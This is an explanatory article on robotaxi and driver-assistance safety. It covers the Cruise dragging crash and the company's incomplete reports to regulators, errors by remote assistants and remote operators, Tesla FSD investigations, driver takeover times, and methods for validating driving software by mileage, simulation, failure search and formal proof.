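| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
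| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Once the woman landed in front of the Cruise car, the first impact was very hard to avoid. Exponent calculated that the car's software would have had to command braking at that instant to miss her completely. It did so half a second later, and a human driver would probably have taken more than a second.

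Koopman argued that the car should have been going slower. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were also consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before it hit her. The software checked whether either of them would get in the car's way, but not whether they might hit each other.

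The car's second movement was much easier to avoid. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was (an emergency stop) or moved it to the edge of the road (an "outermost lane stop"), depending partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was struck.

The software chose to pull over because it wrongly placed the woman beside the car. It calculated where a collision had occurred from the object's tracked position just before impact. She was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a less serious side impact. It had also stopped tracking her as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the choice, because it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

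The car was already in the outermost lane, but the stored map had the wrong label on the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as a suitable place to stop. According to Exponent, the false side impact and the map error both contributed to the movement. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite the first error.

The car dragged her for 20 feet (6.1 metres). Her legs were visible to its left side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion until one of the front wheels spun. The difference in wheel rotation triggered one of Cruise's fault levels, and the car slowed to a stop with a rear tyre on her leg. Without that response, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A response designed for equipment faults therefore ended the pullover, although Exponent found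 no equipment fault that had contributed to the crash.

The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman concluded that a car should not move after a crash until it has accounted for every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on.

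In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. It estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It also said that the car would have stayed still on October 2 with the new software.

That estimate may have been optimistic. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. If such collisions happen once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 39%, compared with about 5% if they happen once every 100 million. A single crash can't establish the true rate, but it fits a rate near one every 10 million miles better than one near every 100 million.

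### What Cruise told regulators

An engineer reported the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew of it before the company began briefing officials that day. Staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings. At the briefing for NHTSA, a Cruise director paused it at the point of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, though the company sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later.

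San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Reporters saw a shorter version that left out the dragging.

Cruise's first two written reports also omitted that the car had pulled the woman forward after the collision. NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. The first report, which a paralegal drafted, ended with the collision. In the second, due after ten days, Cruise wrote that it had nothing to update. It described how the car had pulled her forward only in the third report, in November, after pressure from General Motors.

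California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later the company stopped driverless operations everywhere. By then, its cars had continued to use the defective software for more than three weeks. The omission mattered because any of them could have made the same decision to pull over.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence to date did not show that Cruise had meant to mislead them. However, the U.S. Attorney's Office later announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that the company would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The deferred prosecution agreement runs for three years, according to Claims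 Journal (2024).

NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024). Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its staff. The woman survived and reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

### Cars that stop in the way

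By the summer of 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted emergency scenes, according to Koopman (2024) in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*. That August, a long line of Cruise cars came to a standstill in the city's North Beach district. Koopman suggested that criticism of such incidents may have led Cruise to program the immediate pullover. The unredacted parts of the investigation give no reason for the pullover beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

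On August 17, a Cruise robotaxi with a green light failed to yield to a fire truck that was crossing with its lights and siren on. A passenger in the robotaxi was hurt, and the state told Cruise to halve its active fleet. Limiting fleet size reduces the number of cars that can block streets at the same time, but it does little to improve how each car drives.

In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* attributed this to confusion over the missing signals. Drivers are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, which means stopping and then taking turns to proceed.

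A power failure is more disruptive than one stalled robotaxi because the whole fleet faces the same problem at once. Suppose 500 cars each pass 20 intersections an hour, and a car stalls at one working light in 10,000. The fleet then has one stall an hour. If the lights go out and cars stall at one intersection in 100, there are 100 stalls an hour. If each lasts ten minutes, about 17 cars are blocking intersections at any moment. If they all need help from the same remote staff, the stalls last longer and more intersections are blocked.

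The definition of a minimal risk condition covers only a single vehicle, so it doesn't address this problem. Each car in the example may have reached a stable stop with little risk to itself, even though together the stopped cars delay ambulances all over the city.

The company could narrow the domain so that dispatch sends no more cars into the area without power. But dozens of cars may already be there, and ordering them all to stop immediately would cause the traffic jam that the order was meant to prevent. They need to be able to drive out through dark intersections or find somewhere harmless to park, so engineers have to verify those abilities even if the domain requires working traffic lights.

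### What a complete stopping rule would contain

After a collision, the central question is whether to stay or move. Let s be the chance per minute that staying put leads to a serious injury, t the number of minutes until somebody can check the scene, and q the chance that moving would seriously injure someone. The car should wait if

s × t < q

On a city street at night, the risk of waiting, s, might be one in 100,000 per minute. If a remote assistant can check within two minutes, the total risk of waiting is one in 50,000. If the car has just run over something it can't identify, the risk of moving, q, might be one in 20, so moving would be 2,500 times as dangerous as waiting.

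In the fast lane of a dark freeway, s might be one in 200 per minute, so a two-minute wait carries a risk of one in 100. If the car has hit a strip of tyre that its sensors tracked clearly throughout, q might be one in 10,000, and the car should move at once. These numbers are invented, but they show why Cruise's software needed a better estimate of q than it could get from a single judgment about which side had been hit.

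A full rule would also have to cover at least these points:

1. **When to stop.** The car should stop before it enters a hazard such as deep water, while it is still somewhere it can safely stay.
2. **Missing people.** If the car loses track of a person near the point of impact, the rule should assume that the person is still there, possibly underneath.
3. **Where to stop.** The car should check the whole route to a stopping place as well as the place itself. In Atlanta, the car park that Knudsen's car chose was under water.
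4. **Permission to move.** The rule should state who can approve a movement, what that person must be able to see, and what the car does if nobody answers.
5. **Changing conditions.** A good place to stop can become a bad one if water rises or an ambulance arrives, so the car has to keep reassessing it.
6. **Calling for help.** Somebody has to contact the emergency services. Neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have done so in 2023, and a bystander made the call about two minutes after the crash.
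7. **The rest of the fleet.** When several cars stop for the same reason, the company should keep others from driving into the same trouble.

Some of these requirements conflict. An ambulance may arrive behind a car that is waiting for permission to move and may have a person trapped under it. A time limit on the wait would eventually clear the road, but it would also let the car drive off before anyone had looked underneath. In San Francisco, the emergency crew asked Cruise's remote staff, through the car's voice link, to keep the car still while the crew freed the woman trapped under it.

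## Relying on a person as the backstop

In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected to the car only after it had started dragging the woman. A person can only prevent harm if they learn of the problem while there is still time to change what the car does. Companies use people as backstops in three ways:

| | Remote assistance | Teleoperation | Supervising driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must notice | The answer to a question from the car | Everything close to the car, on every side | That the system is about to make a mistake |
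| Time available | Often many seconds, if the car is waiting | A second or less once the car is moving | Often one to three seconds |
| Information | Images and a short prompt | Delayed images, and no feel for the car's motion | A direct view, but perhaps after a long spell of not looking |
| If the person is wrong | The car may reject the advice, if its software can tell | The car generally goes where the person steers it | Usually nothing else prevents the crash |

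### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two lanes each way and a left-turn lane but no divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

According to the NTSB, which reviewed video of the scene, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the other way. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus's extended stop arms, and another car followed it.

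Waymo had finished repairing its school bus software about eight weeks earlier. This time the software stopped the car, but the car set off again after a person gave a wrong answer. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's latest inquiry also came after the repair, but does not say how many involved remote assistance.

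The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No." The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it combines the questions of whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An assistant who thought the answer to either was no would reply "No." The assistant might also have inferred from the passing cars that the bus had finished loading.

### When an answer should override a rule

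Letting a person overrule the car makes sense because the car is sometimes wrong. It might stop for a retired school bus parked at the kerb, and it would stay there if nobody could release it. But a remote assistant can be wrong too, so the software should weigh the assistant's answer against its own evidence.

Suppose the software is 90% sure a bus has its signals on, and assistants misjudge one bus in 50. In 1,000 encounters, the signals are on in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "no" in 18 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and assistants correctly answer "no" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "no" answers, or about 16%, would send the car past a bus that is loading children. The car should keep waiting despite a "no" if passing such a bus is more than about five times as harmful as a needless wait, which it surely is.

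If the software had estimated only a 10% chance that the signals were on, 2 of 884 "no" answers would be wrong, and driving on would be much easier to defend. Waymo has not published what its software estimated in Austin, or whether it makes any such comparison.

A second assistant could check every "no". If the two made mistakes independently, they would both be wrong about only one bus in 2,500. But they would be looking at the same images, so a poor camera angle could mislead both.

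Another solution is to treat the two answers differently, like the compromise for strangers' hand signals. A "yes" would be enough to keep the car stopped, but a "no" would release it only if the cameras also showed that the stop arms had folded or the bus had moved off. This would probably have prevented the Austin violation. The drawback is that a car facing a bus that had broken down or had a faulty stop arm might block the road until somebody came to move the car.

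### What companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote operators. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on the results, sharply criticizes the industry.

All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

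That is a sensible response when the person doesn't answer, but a wrong answer is harder to guard against. A vehicle requests help when its software can't settle a question, so it may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer. A truck can check whether a suggested path is clear because its sensors measure that directly, but checking whether a bus's signals are "active" may require the same judgment that the vehicle needed the person to make. The senator's office cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances.

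None of the companies would disclose how often people help their vehicles. May Mobility said the figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. That is a fair objection to using them to rank companies, but without the number of requests, outsiders can't tell how rare a wrong answer like the one in Austin is.

Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how often its remote assistants can help each car. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one for every 43 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or 2.8 per car. The real number must be lower, since some of the 70 deal with collisions and the police.

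Waymo's assistants do not passively watch live video, and the car resolves most of its requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. This lets a small staff serve a large fleet, but it also means assistants have not seen what led up to each request.

The senator's office also compared latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the person:

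| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not listed |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company checks every assistant's driving history and tests for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. Familiarity with American rules could still matter, because not every country requires drivers to stop for a school bus coming the other way.

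In the Austin case, however, the assistant seems more likely to have misread the scene or the prompt than to have been hampered by distance or a foreign licence. The assistant was in Michigan, and a delay of 150 milliseconds would not have mattered because the car was stationary and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. The senator's office asked whether the assistant had received outdated images, but the images would have had to be many seconds old to explain the error.

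### Driving from afar

Delay matters much more when a remote operator is steering. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, before the operator has begun to react.

Tesla lets its remote operators drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph. It is the only one of the seven companies to authorise this, according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026). Until May 2026, Tesla kept the narratives in its federal crash reports confidential. When it released 17 of them that month, two turned out to describe crashes under remote control, and three more have followed:

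| Date | Place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | The car would not go forward. The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | The operator took over to help with navigation and hit a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | The operator was recovering the car from a dead-end road, went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
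| August 2026 | Dallas | The car was between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forward and touched the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | The operator drove through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster and hit the dumpster | About 1 mph |

The details of the first three crashes come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), and those of the August crashes come from Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026). The last three crashes damaged only property.

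Five of Tesla's 36 robotaxi crash reports involve a remote takeover. Lambert observes that all five takeovers ended in a collision, which follows from companies filing these reports only after crashes. Tesla has not disclosed how many times operators have taken over, so the crash rate is unknown. It would be one in ten if they had taken over 50 times, and one in a thousand if they had taken over 5,000 times. Operators also get the hardest cases, since they take over when the software is stuck.

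Delay may have contributed to the two faster crashes, but it is a poor explanation for the August ones, because a car travelling at 0.4 mph moves only about five centimetres in 300 milliseconds. A more plausible problem is the difficulty of judging narrow gaps through cameras. A driver in the seat can lean out of the window or feel a wheel start to climb a kerb. In July 2025 and January 2026, a Tesla safety monitor was in the car and had asked for the remote help. The published accounts do not record whether the monitor tried to stop the car before it crashed.

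Leaving the car's automatic braking on while a person steers would help prevent it from hitting a parked SUV. But the sensors that trigger the braking may also be the reason the car is stuck. If the software mistakes tall grass for a wall, the operator has to be able to override it, and the override will also work when there is a tree stump in the grass. Allowing the override only at very low speed would limit the damage but not prevent the collision.

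Waymo has a much narrower tool. The company told the senator that specially trained staff in the United States can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a traffic lane. As of February 2026, it had never used the tool outside training. Waymo's other assistants can't move the car directly, so if the car's software doesn't act on their advice, the car may have to wait for someone to reach it in person.

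### How quickly drivers lose attention and take over

A driver in the seat has the best view of the road and full control of the car, but may have to watch for hours before the car makes a mistake. People are bad at this. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour.

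Something similar happens in cars. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) studied volunteers who used driver assistance in everyday driving. After a month with a Volvo system that both steered and controlled speed, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. A system that performs well probably makes this worse, since each uneventful trip gives the driver another reason to relax. Uber's safety operator in Tempe had also looked away from the road.

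People also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019), an analysis of 129 studies, found that people usually respond faster in an emergency. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and they responded faster to a sound or a vibration than to a visual alert alone.

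Both papers deal mostly with drivers who received a request to take over. If the system makes a mistake without detecting it, the driver gets no request and must first notice that something is wrong.

A delay of a second or two in the driver's response can decide whether a car stops in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph when a stationary truck becomes visible through fog 100 metres ahead. A driver who is watching the road and brakes at 8 m/s² after one second stops in about 82 metres. A driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking hits the truck at about 57 mph.

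### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024. Because FSD relies only on cameras, Tesla added software to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this "degradation detection" warned the driver too late or not at all in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

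All nine incidents in the investigation were crashes, with one death and one reported injury. Tesla's records included additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This fault is particularly hard for a supervising driver to catch. The driver may see glare or dust through the windscreen but can't tell how badly it affects the cameras. If the car keeps driving smoothly and shows no warning, the driver may reasonably assume that the system is still working properly.

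Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. When the agency finished the first stage of its investigation in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

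Tesla has also said that its "direct photon counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If that is right, it would deal with one of the conditions in the investigation, but not with fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002). iFeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, put the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million, up from 2.4 million in the first stage. The agency's 18-month target for this stage runs until about September 2027.

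In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla started removing radar from its cars in 2021, and radar generally works better than cameras in fog and dust. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in keeping radar, but the document's contents are not public.

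The agency also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. There may be a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message, and the research on takeovers suggests that removing the sound would make drivers slower to take over.

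### Red lights and wrong lanes

On October 9, 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, PE25012, into FSD running red lights and driving into the wrong lanes. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which carries a Xinhua news agency story, lists 2.88 million cars and 58 reports at the investigation's opening, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. NHTSA is also examining how FSD behaves at railway crossings.

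These mistakes don't depend on poor visibility, so an attentive driver ought to be able to catch them, but there is very little time to do so. A car approaching a red light at 40 mph has to start braking about 53 metres before the line to stop comfortably, at 3 m/s². Until then, the driver can't tell from the car's motion whether it is going to stop. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 38 metres to stop. That leaves 15 metres, which the car covers in less than a second, for the driver to realise that the system has missed the light.

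A cautious driver could brake earlier at every red light, but would then be doing what the system is meant to do. A system that gave drivers a fair chance to step in might start slowing sooner or clearly show that it had recognised the light.

The eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation passed in June 2026. In September, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still called the case a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced an upgrade or a recall since.

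It is hard to divide responsibility for a crash between the system and the driver. Stephen Field, aged 82, died in New Jersey in July 2025 when a Tesla Model 3 drove through a stop sign and hit his car. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The public record does not establish whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. The report also does not prove that the system was driving at the stop sign, because the federal order requiring these reports also covers systems switched off shortly before a crash.

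*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November, again from heavily redacted records. A supervising driver can also cause a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported the NTSB's finding that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

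### Tesla's position on supervision

Tesla formally holds the driver responsible at all times. It advertises on its website that FSD (Supervised) "Drives for You" and explains in a footnote that the driver must actively supervise and that the car is not autonomous. It also says the system makes driving safer, a claim that depends on how Tesla measures crash rates.

Other statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have given a different impression. When a user asked whether drivers could now text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also wrote that the system "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla posted that it could drive in a whiteout. Another Tesla post included a video of people dancing and moving their seats back until they could not reach the steering wheel.

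The footnote may help Tesla in court, but a driver who believes the posts will be slower to take over. NHTSA listed 15 such statements and asked whether each implied more automation than the system has. The agency wrote that drivers in the nine visibility crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in.

The agency also asked Tesla to list every position in which drivers may place their hands and everything they may do while using FSD. It asked Tesla to assess how each affects drivers' ability to intervene and to provide any data on reaction times. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026.

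## Testing the vehicle before release

Before selling a driver assistance system, a maker can measure how quickly drivers take over. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its maker has to find out before release how often the car itself will make a dangerous mistake. The maker can estimate the rate of minor collisions by driving the car on public roads with a safety operator and counting crashes, but deaths are too rare to measure this way. In 2013, American drivers had about one death every 92 million miles.

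### The arithmetic of test miles

If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the number of deaths in m miles follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing none is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λm)

To claim with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than some rate λ, the maker must drive far enough that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

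e^(−λm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, m is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, reached the same figure by treating each mile as a separate trial. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the maker would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

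Injuries and crashes are more common, so Kalra and Paddock found that they need far fewer miles. All the figures below are for 95% confidence:

| What the maker wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| The car is no worse, if the test has no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
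| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large fleet can now cover 275 million miles, the smallest of the figures for deaths. Waymo's 4,488 cars would take about 20 months if each drove 100 miles a day. But they would be carrying the public during those miles, and the software would change many times before they finished.

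The formula assumes a constant λ, but a new release can change it. If the same fleet received new software every month, each version would drive about 13.5 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that the version's rate was below about 22 deaths per 100 million miles, about 20 times the human rate. Most of the code stays the same between releases, so miles driven on earlier versions still provide some evidence about the new one. How much they provide depends on whether the change affects safety, which can't be determined from those miles, as the prediction change behind Waymo's school bus recall showed.

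Makers also have evidence about a car's safety besides its mileage. A researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues argued in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence a maker already has. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it causes 5. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that the car has the higher death rate falls to about 1%. If they had started with a 50% chance of each rate, it would still be almost 10%. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which has to come from other kinds of test.

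### Replay and simulation

A company with millions of miles of recordings can run new software on them overnight. In open-loop replay, the software receives the recorded sensor data, and engineers compare its decisions with the original driver's. The recording doesn't respond to those decisions. If the software brakes half a second late, the next image still shows the road from the original driver's position, so errors never build up. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between earlier open-loop scores and performance in closed-loop simulation, where each decision changes what the car encounters next.

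Closed-loop simulation needs an artificial world, which *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) creates by using a generative model to draw what the front camera would see and having other road users follow their recorded paths. The recorded human driving completed all 90 test events in this world. The planner made the same decision to go or stop on real images and the simulator's versions of them in 99.0% of frames, but the other 1% could include many of the difficult decisions. Because other road users' paths are fixed, a cyclist also won't swerve if the simulated car comes too close.

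Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is easier than the real road creates false confidence, while one that is harder or simply odd creates false alarms, and engineers spend time repairing faults the car doesn't have. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, 76% of which tried to reduce it. Only 61 measured more than one aspect of the gap, such as both sensing and vehicle motion. They warn that more realistic images alone do not make simulated test results more reliable.

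An experiment with a model car produced both kinds of error. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a digital copy of a small car and its indoor tracks. They tested a modular system, which detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path, and an end-to-end network that turned camera images directly into steering. Each drove in full simulation, in the real car with simulated sensor data, in the real car with virtual objects added to real sensor data (mixed reality), and entirely for real. On an easy track, neither system failed in any setting. These are the failures in harder conditions:

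| System and track | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The researchers then gave the modular planner the true positions of the obstacles, and all eight real runs succeeded. The failures had therefore come from sensing, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensors were better than the real ones. The simulated car also travelled 30% farther than the real one at the same throttle, but this error mattered less.

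Tests on a model car moving at less than 1 m/s are a poor guide to how often a robotaxi maker's simulator is wrong. The samples are also small, and a system with no failures in eight runs could still have a true failure rate of about 30%. But the end-to-end results are hard to explain by chance, and they show that the same simulator can predict too many failures on one track and too few on another.

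Image quality alone can change a test result. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving model failed all three runs in a standard simulator and completed all three when the simulator used images built from real scenes. Other errors appear only when somebody drives a real vehicle. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared 98 simulated stunts with real ones and found a simulator defect that neither set of data revealed on its own.

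Once engineers know how a simulator differs from the road, they can correct for it. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle by pairing 138 real drives through intersections with simulated copies and running 781 more drives in simulation alone. Roughly, their method takes the average from the many simulated drives and adjusts it by the average difference within the pairs. Real driving alone would have needed 807 drives for the same precision.

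The saving was large because the real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. There was almost no saving for a four-legged robot whose simulator had a correlation of only 0.07 with reality. The method estimates averages, and a car can keep a comfortable average distance but still hit somebody once in a million intersections. Luo and colleagues say the method does not cover such rare, severe failures.

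### Searching for failures

Most of the driving in random simulation is uneventful. In a simple test, a pedestrian might start crossing at any of 20 moments, from any of 15 places and at any of 10 speeds, in front of a car travelling at one of 10 speeds. That makes 30,000 combinations, of which perhaps only a handful end in a collision. A search program runs a few combinations at random, measures how close the car comes to the pedestrian in each, and keeps altering the closest ones until one ends in a crash.

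Much of the research is about choosing what to alter in a test. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) tests Baidu's Apollo driving software by looking for conflicts between road users and then trying to turn them into collisions. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ranks points in a simulated drive by their predicted risk and searches around the riskiest. In one comparison, this method found 93 collisions by a driving model called InterFuser and needed about three attempts per collision. A ranking based only on the distance to other road users found 30 and needed about 11 attempts per collision.

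Engineers can't convert 93 collisions into a crash rate, because the program searches for dangerous situations, and those it finds may be very unlikely on the road. A search that finds no collisions is also weak evidence of safety, because the program can vary only what someone thought to include. For example, a program that always makes vehicles travel in the direction they face would never produce the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix.

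The choice of simulator also affects which failures testing finds. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a fast simulator with a slower, more detailed one. Using only the fast simulator can waste time on failures that the detailed one would not show or, worse, miss real problems that only the detailed one would show. The method therefore uses the detailed simulator whenever it predicts that the two will give different results.

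### Closed-course tests

On a closed course, engineers can repeatedly test how a car responds to a dummy child or a school bus without endangering anyone. The tests use the car's real brakes, tyres and sensors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) treats such tests as a realistic supplement to road testing, but points out that engineers can't reproduce the weather and light exactly.

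The number of runs limits what the tests can prove. If a car completes 59 runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time in that situation. A fleet that meets 1,000 school buses a week could still pass almost 50 of them illegally. The result also applies only to the bus, parking position and stretch of road used in the test. Closed-course tests are best for finding crude faults and checking the values assumed in a simulation or proof, such as how hard the car can brake on a wet road.

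### Proving that a planner keeps a rule

A formal proof can cover every case, including cases that no test has produced. For example, the proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers every combination of speeds within its assumptions. For software with a limited number of states, a program can check them all.

In a hypothetical example, a car's planner waits for a school bus unless it classifies the car as impeding traffic. The car has already stopped, and the rule requires it to stay stopped while the bus's signal is on.

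| Bus signal | Classified as impeding | Planner's action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | No | Wait | Kept |
| On | Yes | Drive off | Broken |
| Off | No | Drive off | Kept |
| Off | Yes | Drive off | Kept |

The check finds the fault in the second row even if the current prediction software has never classified a car waiting for a bus as impeding. Driving a million miles with that software would not have revealed the fault. A similar check might have caught the fault behind Waymo's school bus recall, if Waymo's planner had a comparable structure.

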